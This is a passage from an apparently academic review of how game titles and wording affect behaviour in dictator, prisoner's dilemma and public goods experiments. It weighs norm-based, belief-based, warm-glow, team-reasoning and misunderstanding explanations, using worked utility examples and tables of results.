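The formula correctly predicts the direction of the main changes. Equal splits become more common, gifts of less than half become rarer, and the share of dictators who keep everything hardly changes. But the predicted changes are too small. Equal splits rose by 18 percentage points, compared with a predicted rise of about 7, and the average amount left for the recipient rose by 65 cents, compared with a predicted 18 cents or so.

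This shortfall may be partly due to chance. Each game had only about 50 dictators, so the 18-point increase has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, and the true increase could be as small as the formula implies. If chance doesn't explain the shortfall, either the ratings understate how much the norm changed or something else also encouraged equal splits in the bully game.

The formula also has difficulty explaining the 24 of 52 dictators in the standard game who gave $1 to $4. If everyone took the action with the highest score, nobody would leave the recipient $1 to $4 in either game, whatever their norm weight, because the ratings fall steeply at first and then level off. In the standard game, keeping $6 instead of $5 lowers the rating by 0.73, while keeping $10 instead of $9 lowers it by only 0.16. A dictator willing to accept the first drop would therefore get a higher score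 by keeping everything. The formula accounts for those 24 dictators only through the randomness in the logit.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov avoid this problem by assuming the opposite shape. In their model, a dictator who keeps x out of a total of 2 has utility

x − φ × g(|x − 1|)

where φ is the person's sensitivity to norms and the cost g grows faster and faster as the dictator moves away from an equal split. If g is the square of the distance, for example, a dictator with φ = 1 keeps 1.5 out of 2, or $7.50 out of $10. People with φ = 0.5 or less keep everything, and people with a very high φ keep just over half. This produces gifts in between, but it doesn't match the ratings that Krupka and Weber collected, in which the first dollar above half does the most damage. Their own formula could also produce such gifts if each extra dollar mattered much less to a dictator than the one before.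 Krupka and Weber assumed that all dollars count equally, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

### What acting appropriately is worth

The two weights also let us express appropriateness in dollars. Moving from a very inappropriate action (N = −1) to a very appropriate one (N = 1) adds 2γ to the score, and each dollar adds β, so the move is worth 2γ/β = 2 × 1.858 ÷ 0.656 = $5.66.

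This also explains why the order reversed in the worked example. At $5.66 for two rating points, one point is worth $2.83. In the standard game, choosing the equal split over keeping everything gains 1.67 points, worth $4.73, but costs $5. In the bully game it gains 1.83 points, worth $5.18, for the same $5. The reversal happens only if the price of compliance is between about $5.46 and $5.99. The estimate, with a standard error of $0.49, is too imprecise to establish that the average dictator falls within this range. The example shows that a modest change in ratings can change a close decision, but most people's decisions won't be that close.

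A stronger test is whether the same weights work in other experiments. Krupka and Weber had their raters judge the actions in several earlier dictator games, then re-estimated the weights from the choices people had made in those games.

One of these experiments, by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, let dictators opt out and receive $10, in which case the recipient got nothing and never learned about the game. Most dictators took this option when it was free, and average sharing fell by about half. Opting out pays both people the same as playing and keeping everything, but raters judged it far less harshly (−0.07 compared with −0.82). With the weights from the standard and bully games, opting out scores 6.43, well above any other action. When Krupka and Weber estimated new weights from the 183 people in this experiment, the price of compliance was $5.68, almost the same as before.

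The other was List's experiment, described earlier, in which people gave less when they could also take $1 from the recipient. The ratings fit this result as well. Giving nothing was rated −0.75 in the ordinary game but only −0.26 when the dictator could have taken money instead. Complying with the norm cost only $2.67 here. The norm weight was close to its value in the other experiments, but the weight on each dollar was about twice as high.

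The lower price may reflect the amount of money involved. Dictators divided $5 in List's game and $10 in the other experiments, so $2.67 and $5.66 are similar shares of the money, at 53% and 57%. If the price of compliance rises with the stakes, then γ/β isn't a fixed rate at which people exchange money for approval. Krupka and Weber found that weights from the $10 games predicted too much fair behaviour in the $5 game, and they expect much higher stakes to require different weights too.

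| Experiment | Money to divide | What changed | Value of 2γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and bully games | $10 | Who holds the money at the start, and whether the dictator gives or takes | $5.66 |
| Lazear, Malmendier and Weber | $10 | A new option to avoid the game | $5.68 |
| List | $5 | A new option to take $1 | $2.67 |

Krupka and Weber also used their first set of weights, unchanged, to predict behaviour in the two older experiments, and the predicted effects were broadly right. The same weights predicted the main result of an experiment in which dictators could avoid learning how their choice would affect the recipient, and many used their ignorance as an excuse to act selfishly. These tests are more demanding than fitting new weights to each set of choices, because the predictions could easily have been wrong.

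The reanalyses support the claim that appropriateness affects choices, but they are less informative about wording, because List and Lazear and colleagues both added options. Opting out also keeps the recipient from learning of the game, which would appeal to a dictator who simply dislikes disappointing people. Only the comparison of the standard and bully games tests whether redescribing the same payoffs changes behaviour by changing what seems appropriate.

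Krupka and Weber also used that comparison to check whether the norm weight itself changed, by re-estimating the model with γ allowed to differ between the two games. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, which fits their view that the frame changes how people judge the actions and not how much they care about the judgement. With 106 dictators, though, the test could have missed a moderate change in γ.

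### People who care more about rules

Krupka and Weber's estimate of γ is an average. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov wanted to know whether individuals differ in how much they care about norms, and whether a person who cares in one setting also cares in another. They had people complete the traffic-light task and then play an unrelated economic game.

In one experiment, 72 people played a public goods game for ten rounds. Without telling them, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped those who had waited longest at the lights separately from those who had waited least. Both kinds of group first contributed 58% of their tokens. By the last round, the groups that had waited longest contributed 64% and the others 29%. The gap is large, especially since so many people had waited at every light that some of them ended up in the "rule-breaking" groups.

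Kimbrough and Vostroknutov found no relationship between waiting at red lights and contributing in 28 groups formed at random, where contributions fell over time as usual. This suggests that people who wait are not simply more generous, since generous people should contribute more in these groups too. The two researchers concluded that the norm in this game is to contribute as long as the others do. People who care about the norm can keep cooperation going among themselves, but they stop contributing when their partners stop.

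To check this, they used Krupka and Weber's method with 205 other people, some of whom rated contributions to the public good. These raters considered high contributions appropriate in every case, but judged low contributions less harshly when the rest of the group had contributed little. This kind of norm depends on what other players do, which people rating choices in a dictator game don't have to consider.

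A dislike of inequality could produce the same pattern of contributions. The player with β = 0.7 in Fehr and Schmidt's model also contributes when others do and stops when they stop. But nobody in that model has a reason to wait at a red light on a screen, so it can't explain why waiting there is correlated with sustained cooperation later.

The results from the dictator game are weaker. Among 67 dictators, those who had waited longer gave more, but the correlation was only 0.19, and one that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The seven or so people who waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the seven who waited least, but these groups are too small to say much about the size of the difference. Ratings and behaviour also differed in a trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenters triple, and the other decides how much to return. Raters thought it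 most appropriate to return everything, but hardly anyone returned more than half.

How much people care about norms should affect whether they respond to a new description. In Krupka and Weber's formula, people who care only about money keep everything in both the standard and bully games, and people who care a great deal about norms split equally in both. Only people in between, for whom money and appropriateness are nearly balanced, switch. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov could have used their traffic-light task to look for such people, but they described each of their economic games in only one way.

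## The case for beliefs about what others will do

Many people cooperate only if they expect others to cooperate too. The main rival to the norm explanation is that a game's title changes only this expectation, not what players want.

Dufwenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people each choose *a* or *b*. If both choose *a*, they get 9 each, and if both choose *b*, they get 7 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose *b* gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does. If an experimenter calls this "the let's-get-9 game", players may well expect each other to choose *a*. If the experimenter calls it "the let's-get-7 game", they may settle on *b*. The name can matter even if nobody finds one choice more acceptable than the other.

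### When a belief changes a choice

In a prisoner's dilemma, selfish players defect whatever they expect, so beliefs matter only to people who care about more than their own money. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that defecting on a cooperator makes a player feel guilty, which is as bad as losing 3. If the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, the two choices are worth

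cooperate: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

defect: (5 − 3) × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Cooperating is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means p is above 0.5. At p = 0.4, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.4, so the player defects. If a friendlier title raises p to 0.6 without changing the payoffs or the guilt, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.6, so the player cooperates.

Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Both players like mutual cooperation best, but each would rather defect if the other defects. The game has one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect.

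The example works only because the guilt depends on what the other player does. If guilt lowered the payoff from every defection by 3, even against another defector, defecting would be worth 4p − 2. This is always less than the 3p from cooperating, so the player would cooperate whatever they expected. The example also depends on the amount of guilt. A player whose guilt lowers the payoff by less than 2 always defects, and one whose guilt lowers it by 5 cooperates whenever p is above one quarter, so neither would react to a change in p from 0.4 to 0.6.

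### Taking away the guesswork

If a game's title affects play by changing what players expect others to do, it should have no effect when they don't have to guess. Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar tested this in *Social Framing Effects* (2012) with first-year economics students in Stockholm. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 50 kronor each (about $7) and two defectors earned 20 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 5. The instructions called it either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game and were otherwise identical.

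In the first experiment, 448 students chose whether to cooperate. Some played the ordinary game, in which both players chose at the same time. For the others, a computer chose the partner's move, cooperating as often as real players had when the game had the same title. These students knew about this procedure but not the rate of cooperation. Their partners received the resulting money without learning that there was a game.

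| Who chose the partner's move | Students | Stock Market Game | Community Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Södertörn University College | 32.7% | 53.0% |
| The partner | Stockholm School of Economics | 20.7% | 34.6% |
| The partner | All | 26.4% | 44.9% |
| A computer | Södertörn University College | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| A computer | Stockholm School of Economics | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| A computer | All | 26.8% | 28.7% |

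The Community title raised the share of students who cooperated by 18.5 percentage points when both players chose, but by only 2 points when a computer chose for the partner. If the title mattered equally in both cases, a difference this large in the expected direction would occur about 3% of the time.

This counts against the idea that the Community title simply makes people want to cooperate. Suppose each krona the partner receives is worth α kronor to the player. Cooperating with a cooperator is then better than defecting if 50 + 50α > 80 + 5α, or α > 2/3. Cooperating with a defector requires only α > 1/4. If the title raised α from 0.2 to 0.7, the player would go from always defecting to always cooperating. This would happen no matter who chose the partner's move, because the partner gets the money either way. A norm that tells people to cooperate whatever others do would also apply no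 matter who chose the partner's move.

The simplest belief account also has trouble explaining this result. The guilty player in the worked example cares only about what the partner does, and the computer cooperated as often as people did. The account can explain the result only if students expected the computer to behave differently or cared about whether the partner had a choice.

Ellingsen and colleagues favour a model in which some players are egoists and the rest are conditional altruists, who care about a partner only if the partner has no more money than they do and is not an egoist. If conditional altruists value such a partner's money as much as their own, mutual cooperation among them can be an equilibrium when both players choose and at least half of all players are conditional altruists. When a computer chooses for the partner, the required share rises to about 82%, because some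 of the benefit of cooperating goes to egoists and a partner who "defects" may be a conditional altruist whose move the computer chose.

People might also cooperate in a Community Game to look good to their partner. In a second experiment, with 137 students, the computer again chose the partner's move, but the partner now learned the rules and saw what the student had done. The title still made no significant difference, and cooperation was slightly lower under the Community title. This doesn't entirely rule out that people cooperate to look good, since they may feel more pride or shame in front of someone who also had to choose.

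The third experiment had 272 students and let one player in each pair move first. The second movers stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so they didn't have to guess what the first mover would do. In the worked example, a player who sees the other cooperate gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, and so cooperates under any title. If the Community title made people keener to cooperate, second movers should have returned cooperation more often in the Community Game, but they returned it at almost exactly the same rate in both games. First movers' choices didn't differ significantly either, though this is a less clean test because first movers still had to predict the response.

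Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that titles affect beliefs and not preferences. The sequential experiment supports this less strongly than it appears to. All its participants came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the title had raised cooperation by 14 points in the ordinary game, an effect of borderline significance. With about 68 second movers per title, the margin of error could be as large as 17 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a 14-point effect on second movers.

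They also did not measure anyone's beliefs, because they worried that asking beforehand would influence choices and that people asked afterwards would adjust their answers to fit what they had done. The economist Ernst Fehr suggested telling all players how often people had cooperated in the ordinary game under the same title. Players with a human partner and players with a computer-controlled one would then have the same expectations.

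Liberman and colleagues asked the Israeli pilot trainees in their experiment what they expected each other to do. Ellingsen and colleagues report that the trainees were more optimistic under the Community title. But those who expected cooperation were relatively likely to cooperate only under that title. If the title worked through expectations alone, trainees with the same expectation should have made the same choice under both titles. The difference in choices may reflect different plans for later rounds, and there were only 40 trainees.

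### Guilt, reciprocity and a word that backfired

Dufwenberg and colleagues measured first-order beliefs, which are what a player thinks others will do, and second-order beliefs, which are what a player thinks others expect. Neither is a normative expectation, which is a belief about what others think one *should* do.

They matched each kind of belief with a motive. Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than they expect, so it depends on second-order beliefs. In their public goods game, each of three players has 20 tokens and loses half a token for every token contributed. If a player contributes a tokens but thinks the others expect e, the player's utility is

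payoff − G × max(0, e − a)

where G is the guilt for each missing token. If G is above one half, the player contributes exactly e. If G is below one half, the player contributes nothing.

Reciprocity is a desire to return kindness and to pay back unkindness, and in this game it depends on first-order beliefs. Contributing more than 10 tokens counts as kind and contributing fewer as unkind. If a player expects the other two to contribute b tokens between them, the player's utility is

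payoff + Y × (a − 10) × (b − 20)

where Y is how much the player cares about reciprocity. Suppose Y is 0.1. If the player expects the others to contribute 30 in total, each token contributed costs 0.5 but adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 through reciprocity, so the player contributes all 20. If the player expects a total of 16, contributing would mean rewarding unkindness, and the player contributes nothing.

Guilt aversion, a reluctance to give people less than they expect, extends the belief account to games in which nobody has to predict another person's move. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a dictator dividing $1,000, who might give half if the game is called "the let's-split-a-grand game" but only small change if it is called "the German tipping game", because recipients would expect different amounts.

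They recruited 255 people in Bonn, nearly all of them students. Each person played once, in either a give version or a take version, and the instructions called it either "the experiment" or "the community experiment", which made four combinations. After choosing, participants guessed how much the other two had contributed in total, and then what the other two had guessed. Each exactly correct answer earned €20.

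| Average tokens per person | Give | Take | Neutral title | Community title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual contribution | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Contribution expected from others | 7.5 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| What players thought others expected | 8.1 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.8 |

The take wording and the community title both lowered beliefs and contributions. The evidence is very strong for the take wording's effect on beliefs. It is weaker for the title's effects and for either frame's effect on contributions, which are at the edge of statistical significance.

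People who expected others to contribute more generally contributed more themselves, as reciprocity predicts. People also contributed more when they thought others expected more, as guilt aversion predicts, if we exclude those who contributed nothing despite thinking that others expected something. The two kinds of belief were so closely correlated that the experiment can't really separate the two motives. It is also uncertain whether beliefs affected contributions or the reverse, because people who have just contributed little may assume that others are like them.

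The relationship between beliefs and contributions also differed between frames, which is evidence against the view that frames work only by changing what people expect others to contribute. According to the fitted lines, someone who expected the others to contribute 10 tokens each would contribute about 8 in the give version with the community title, but only about 5 in the take version with the same title.

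Dufwenberg and colleagues suspect that the German word *Gemeinschaft* explains why the community title lowered contributions. The word became an ideological slogan after the First World War, and many Germans still associate it with authoritarian values. They also suggest that it may remind students of their dormitory, where nobody cleans the kitchen and few people bring drinks to parties.

To check this, they repeated the give version with 48 students in St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong community spirit. Under the neutral title, these students contributed about as much as those in Bonn (6.8 tokens compared with 5.7). Under the community title, they contributed 10.4 tokens compared with 4.5 in Bonn, and they also expected more from each other. The gap between the universities is clear, but the rise from 6.8 to 10.4 within St. Gallen could be due to chance. If the pattern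 is real, the community title raised cooperation in St. Gallen and lowered it in Bonn, and expectations changed in the same direction as behaviour in both places.

### Measuring beliefs and preferences together

Bernold and colleagues' Zurich experiment, described earlier, also measured expectations. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) reports the full analysis of all 188 students. Students were about as generous towards a stranger under the Community title as under the Wall Street title, even though they had already seen the title when they made those choices. This is further evidence against the idea that a title makes people more altruistic in general.

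The students also stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. These answers did not depend on what they expected the others to contribute. A title that made people want to cooperate more should have raised these amounts, but the Community title did not. Students under the Wall Street title offered somewhat more than those under the Community title, but this was the only significant difference among six comparisons between titles, so it may well be due to chance.

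The repeated game fits the belief account less well. Over ten rounds, students expected others to contribute an average of 11.9 points under the Community title and 9.0 under the Wall Street title. But first-round expectations were almost the same, at 11.0 and 11.2, so the titles can't have started the divergence by making one group more optimistic on average. Students saw their group's results after every round, so expectations may have fallen under the Wall Street title because contributions were falling.

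Students whom the earlier test had classed as prosocial did differ from the start, contributing 76% of their points in the first round under the Community title and 49% under the Wall Street title. By the last round, the figures were 67% and 29%. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community title makes prosocial people more likely to act on preferences they already have. On this reading, the title doesn't change how generous people are or what they expect.

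Beliefs and generosity together account for only part of the difference in contributions between the Community and Wall Street titles. More than half of the difference, about 2 points, remains in a regression that controls for beliefs, generosity and the round. That estimate is imprecise because there were only eight sessions.

Research on leadership has produced conflicting answers to this question. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), Cartwright and Drouvelis had people play a repeated game in which some contributed before others. Contributions were higher when the game was called the Wall Street Game than when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared once they controlled for first- and second-order beliefs, and they concluded that the game's name affects beliefs and not preferences.

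The published version, Cartwright and Drouvelis's *Social framing effects in leadership by example* (2024), reverses that conclusion. It reports two studies and finds that framing effects remained after controlling for beliefs, though contributions were still closely related to beliefs. Contributions were lowest when the game had the Community title and the players were called "first movers" and "second movers" instead of "leaders" and "followers". This was mainly because those who moved first contributed less, which lowered the contributions of those who followed.

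Controlling for beliefs statistically can't settle whether they explain the effect of a game's title. In a repeated game, a title might first change what leaders *want*. If leaders then contributed less, followers would expect less, and the control would attribute to beliefs an effect that began with what leaders wanted. People also report their beliefs imprecisely, so the control will miss some of the effect of beliefs.

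### Are expectations part of the norm?

Supporters of the norm explanation can reply that beliefs about what others will do are part of their explanation, because Bicchieri's account makes them a condition for following a norm. Eriksson and Strimling (2014) also combine norms and beliefs in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*. They describe people as learning mental models of situations from experience. These models can include both norms and expectations about others, and a label may bring the whole model to mind.

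The reply has some merit, because guilt and a conditional norm can lead to the same choices. In Krupka and Weber's formula, suppose β is 1, γ is 2, and people rate defecting on a cooperator 1.5 points below cooperating. Disapproval then lowers the player's utility by 2 × 1.5 = 3, as much as guilt does in the worked example. If people see nothing wrong with defecting on a defector, the player again cooperates only when p is above one half. Researchers could not tell from choices and beliefs alone whether such a player feels guilty or follows a norm.

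In this example, though, the title changes only the player's expectations. The norm explains why the player's choice depends on those expectations, but it is the same under both titles. The claim that wording changes which actions people find *acceptable* would be false, and appropriateness ratings would not change. Norm theories therefore differ in how well they fit the Swedish results.

| What the title changes | Should second movers return cooperation more often in the Community Game? |
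|---|---|
| How strongly people feel they should cooperate, whatever others do | Yes |
| How wrong people think it is to exploit a cooperator | Yes |
| How many others people expect to follow an unchanged norm | No |

Only the last version predicts Ellingsen and colleagues' result, and it gives beliefs the same role as the rival account does. Guilt aversion is harder to classify, because a game's title could change how much cooperation first movers expect in return, and so how guilty a second mover would feel about defecting.

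Krupka and Weber's formula can't explain the results through expectations if each action has a fixed rating. Cooperating in the Swedish game costs 30 kronor when the partner cooperates and 15 when the partner defects, so a more optimistic player expects to give up more money for the same approval and should be less willing to cooperate. Ratings that depend on the partner's action avoid this problem, and the raters in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's study did judge contributions by what the partner did. Supporters of the formula could also argue that a new title changes the ratings when both players choose, but not when one responds to the other or a computer chooses. Ellingsen and colleagues collected no ratings, so nobody can check this with their data.

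Some economists test beliefs and norms against each other. Cartwright, Chai and Xue (2025), in *Leadership in Public Good Games and Private Information on Own Social Value Orientation*, compare a model in which people care about first- and second-order beliefs with one in which they dislike departing from what others commonly do. They argue that privately telling people how prosocial they are should make no difference under the first model. But the norm in their second model is descriptive, so the comparison gives little evidence about what people think they should do.

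The belief account still has to explain why a title would change expectations. Ellingsen and colleagues acknowledge that players may believe the title changes what other people want. Players might also expect more cooperation in a Community Game because they think others will feel obliged to cooperate. Their optimism would then come from a perceived norm, even if nobody actually felt obliged.

Expectations can also come from experience that has little to do with obligation. Students who live with a filthy dormitory kitchen may expect others to leave it dirty and still agree that everyone ought to clean it. If the word *Gemeinschaft* reminded students in Bonn of such places, they could have expected less from each other while judging free riding just as harshly. Dufwenberg and colleagues asked only about contributions and guesses. Ratings of how appropriate contributions were would have shown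 whether the word changed the norm or only the expectations.

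## The case for changed feelings, group thinking or misunderstanding

A new description could also change how people play without changing what they expect others to do or what they think others approve of. It might change how an action feels, make players think as a group, or leave them confused about the game.

### Warm glow and cold prickle

EconPort, an educational website on experimental economics, defines a "warm glow" as the utility, or satisfaction, people get from the act of giving, on top of any they get from the increase in the public good. Someone who only wants a nicer park is just as happy if a stranger pays for it, while someone who gets a warm glow wants to pay for some of it themselves.

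Cold prickle is the discomfort of doing harm. Andreoni suggested that it is weaker than the warm glow, which would explain why people cooperated more when the instructions stressed benefits. One way to write this is to give a player the utility

payoff + w × (benefit to others)

when the instructions stress benefit, and

payoff − c × (harm to others)

when they stress harm. Here w is the good feeling from each cent of benefit and c is the bad feeling from each cent of harm.

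In Andreoni's game, moving a token from the private investment to the group costs its owner half a cent and brings the other four players 2 cents in total. Under the benefit wording, this changes the player's utility by 2w − 0.5, so the player invests in the group if w is above 0.25. Under the harm wording, moving the token spares the others 2 cents of harm and changes the player's utility by 2c − 0.5, so the player invests in the group if c is above 0.25. A player with w = 0.3 and c = 0.2 therefore invests everything in the group under the benefit wording and nothing under the harm wording. If w and c were equal, the wording would make no difference.

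Krupka and Weber's formula also has a payoff and a term that depends on the description. But their term uses a shared judgement of the action, while w and c describe one person's feelings. People can enjoy giving without knowing what others think of it, or even when they know others think it foolish.

Researchers can't distinguish a warm glow from an injunctive norm by looking at choices alone, but they could by also asking people to rate how appropriate each action is. If people rate matching actions the same under both wordings and still play differently, a warm glow could explain the difference, but an injunctive norm could not. Researchers could also tell players how many others disapprove of free riding. That information should affect people who follow norms, but not people who contribute only because it feels good.

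Krupka and Weber's experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the glow of doing good is stronger than the prickle of doing harm. Dictators in the standard game do good by giving, and those in the bully game do harm by taking, so the standard game should produce more generosity. In fact, dictators left recipients more in the bully game. A supporter could plausibly reply that taking money out of someone's envelope feels much worse than keeping tokens out of a shared fund. But then the strength of each feeling varies with the situation, and researchers can't use the theory to predict which description will make people more generous unless they measure the feelings first.

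Few studies have measured these feelings. Gächter and colleagues found in two surveys that people felt no guiltier about free riding in the give version than in the take version. This is evidence against guilt as the reason people cooperate more in the give version. It is less relevant to Andreoni's theory, which depends on the pleasure of contributing.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed the theory of team reasoning. Most game theory assumes that each player asks, "What should I do, given what the others might do?" In team reasoning, a player asks, "What should *we* do?", works out which combination of choices is best for the group, and then does their part.

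In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player reasoning as an individual defects whatever the other does. A team reasoner compares the pair's total earnings, which are 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so the best plan is for both to cooperate. The team reasoner reaches this conclusion without feeling guilty or thinking about anyone's approval.

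The reasoning is harder when the other player may not think this way. Bacharach's theory allows for this doubt. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise defects, and suppose the group judges an outcome by how much its worse-off member gets. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3, mutual defection 1, and any other outcome 0. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected value is

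3 × ω² + 0 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 1 × (1 − ω)² = 1 − 2ω + 4ω²

and if they defect it is 1. Cooperating is therefore better when ω is above one half. If the group cares about total earnings instead, cooperating is worth 2 + 6ω − 2ω² and defecting is worth 2, so team reasoners cooperate however few of them there are.

In Bacharach's theory, whether people think as a team depends on how they see the situation rather than on a choice, and a description can influence how they see it. A title such as "Community Game" could make more players think in terms of "we", which raises ω. If the group cares about its worse-off member, a higher ω can also make cooperating worth the risk for players who already reason as a team.

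Team reasoning and norms predict different responses to a greater temptation to defect. Suppose that defecting on a cooperator pays 5.9 instead of 5. Mutual cooperation is still best for the group, whether the group's goal is to maximize the total payoff or that of the worse-off member, so a team reasoner still cooperates. In Krupka and Weber's model, however, the change can make a player defect. Take a player who expects the other to cooperate, and for whom the disapproval of defecting is as bad as losing 2.5. This player cooperates at the old payoff, because cooperating is worth 3 and defecting only 2.5, but defects at the new payoff, because defecting is then worth 3.4. An experiment could raise the temptation under two titles. The extra cooperation produced by the Community title should fall less if the title works through team reasoning than if it works through approval.

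The two accounts also differ when the group has nothing to gain. In a dictator game, the two people have $10 between them whatever the dictator does, so a team reasoner who cares about total earnings has no reason to prefer any division. A norm can still require the dictator to share. But a team reasoner who cares about the worse-off person would split the money equally, so team reasoning makes a clear prediction only once its supporters specify what groups value.

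Ellingsen and colleagues' Swedish results partly support team reasoning. The Community title hardly mattered when a computer chose for the partner, which makes sense if people find it hard to think of "we" when the other person isn't making a decision. But a second mover who has seen the first mover cooperate can also ask what is best for both. Returning cooperation earned the pair 100 kronor and defecting earned them 85, yet the title didn't make second movers more cooperative, though the experiment was fairly small.

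### Mistaking the incentives

Players may also misunderstand how their choices affect what they earn. A selfish player who wrongly believes that contributing is profitable when others contribute a lot will contribute more when others do, and will look exactly like a conditional cooperator. If one description of the game makes this mistake more common, researchers may think that the description has made people more cooperative.

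Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström tested this with a large internet experiment in Denmark, reported in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments* (2017). They describe its design in *Cooperation, Framing and Political Attitudes* (2017). In 2008, the national statistics office wrote to 18,027 randomly selected residents aged 18 to 80. Those who took part played either a give or a take version in groups of four, and each controlled 50 kroner (about €6.70). The experimenters doubled the money in the fund and split it equally among the four, so each krone a player contributed cost that player half a krone.

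After playing once, participants also stated how much they would contribute for each of 11 possible average contributions by the other three. As in Bernold and colleagues' experiment, these answers show how willing people are to cooperate, whatever they expect from others. Participants then answered six questions, earning 5 kroner for each correct answer. In three, they had to say what a person who cares only about their own earnings would contribute if the others gave an average of 0, 25 or 50 kroner. The correct answer is always 0. The other three questions were about a person who cares only about the others' earnings, and the correct answer is always 50.

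Many people got at least one of these questions wrong. In a study of 2,042 people, Gächter and colleagues report that 51% showed some misunderstanding in the give version and 41% in the take version. Participants had already answered questions about how to calculate earnings and had an on-screen calculator. Apparently, some people who can work out the payoff from a given choice still can't tell which choice serves a given goal.

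Fosgaard and colleagues asked people how much they would contribute at each level of contribution by others, and found that the answers differed significantly between the two versions of the game. When they left out the people who had misunderstood the game, the difference was no longer significant. This is good evidence that misunderstanding can look like a change in preferences. An earlier version of the paper, *Framing and Misperceptions in a Public Good Experiment* (2011), attributes major parts of the framing effect on behaviour to misunderstanding.

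There are two reasons for caution. First, leaving out nearly half of the participants makes any remaining difference harder to detect, and those who understood the game may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how selfish they are. Second, participants answered the six questions after making their choices, so some may have convinced themselves that those choices were profitable. Gächter and colleagues asked 696 students similar questions before the students stated their preferences, and found that excluding those who made mistakes reduced the difference between the versions but did not remove it.

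Misunderstanding also does not explain all of the results from Denmark. *Understanding the nature of cooperation variability*, which uses the same experiment, reports that the description had only a small effect on average contributions but a substantial effect on how much people differed from each other. Differences in what people expected others to contribute explained almost all of the second effect.

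Fosgaard and colleagues also estimated how contributions would change if people in the give version had the expectations, preferences and misunderstandings of those in the take version, changing one of these at a time. The more pessimistic expectations in the take version lowered contributions, but an effect that none of the three measures explained raised them by at least as much. The experiment did not measure norms, feelings or team reasoning, so any of these could explain that effect.

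A norm account predicts that people who fully understand the game will still respond to its description, but they won't if misunderstanding is the whole explanation. Researchers could test this without excluding any players by thoroughly explaining the incentives to a random half of them. The framing effect should be much smaller in that half if misunderstanding causes it.

### Reading a situation into neutral instructions

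A player can calculate every payoff correctly and still have to decide what kind of situation the game resembles. Many economists try to avoid this problem with neutral wording, calling the options "A" and "B" and giving no story, but players may make up their own.

Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, tried to infer that story by comparing neutral instructions with three others. Online, 809 Americans each played a prisoner's dilemma once. One group read neutral instructions. The other groups read that they were on a team with the other player, that the two players could jointly protect themselves against losses, or that they were competitors setting prices in a market. Cooperating always gave the other player 20 cents, but cost the cooperator 8 cents in one version of the payoffs and 16 cents in the other. The rates below are calculated from Engel and Rand's regression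 estimates.

| Wording | Cooperation when it cost 8 cents | Cooperation when it cost 16 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Team | 73% | 48% |
| Protection against losses | 77% | 39% |
| Competition | 57% | 39% |

At both costs, people cooperated significantly less under the competition wording than under the neutral one, while the team wording made no significant difference. Engel and Rand conclude that people see a neutral prisoner's dilemma as a cooperative task unless told otherwise. If so, a Community title may change behaviour little from a neutral title because many players already think of the game that way, while a Wall Street title could change it more.

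This conclusion is indirect, because two descriptions can produce similar behaviour for different reasons. The team wording may have been too weak to change anyone's mind. Each comparison also had only about 200 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 17 to 19 percentage points but not a much smaller one. The protection wording is also hard to explain, because it too describes a joint effort, yet it reduced cooperation by about 15 points when cooperating was expensive.

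Before playing, participants in the experiment had to say which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the other player, and 39% got at least one answer wrong. Their odds of cooperating were about twice those of the other participants, so some cooperation may well have been a mistake. But the competition wording still significantly reduced cooperation among those who answered everything correctly, so misunderstanding can't fully explain its effect.

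Eriksson and Strimling compared the effect of the associations people form on their own in a public goods game with the effect of giving the game a title such as "The Teamwork Game". The two effects were similar, as their paper's title states. Like Engel and Rand, they started from situations they had chosen themselves, whereas Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, let people answer in their own words.

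This experiment had 600 participants, representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. They played a dictator game with 100 points and a trust game in which both players started with 100 points and the experimenter doubled whatever the first player sent. After each decision, they described the everyday situation it most reminded them of. Three research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses sorted the answers into categories such as charity, parenting, dealings with friends or colleagues, and gambling.

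People saw the same game in very different ways. Two randomly chosen participants had an 84% chance of giving answers in different categories for the dictator game, and about an 88% chance for each role in the trust game. About a fifth of dictators thought of charity. For 11% of dictators and 29.5% of first players in the trust game, the closest situation involved no one else. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before each game, so these differences probably don't come from misunderstanding the rules.

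Detemple also called the games a "community decision situation" for some participants and just a "decision situation" for others. The extra word did not significantly change what the dictator game reminded people of, or what the trust game reminded second players of. Among first players in the trust game, the share who thought of a situation involving other people rose from 67% to 74%. This is barely significant, and with three roles to compare it could easily be chance.

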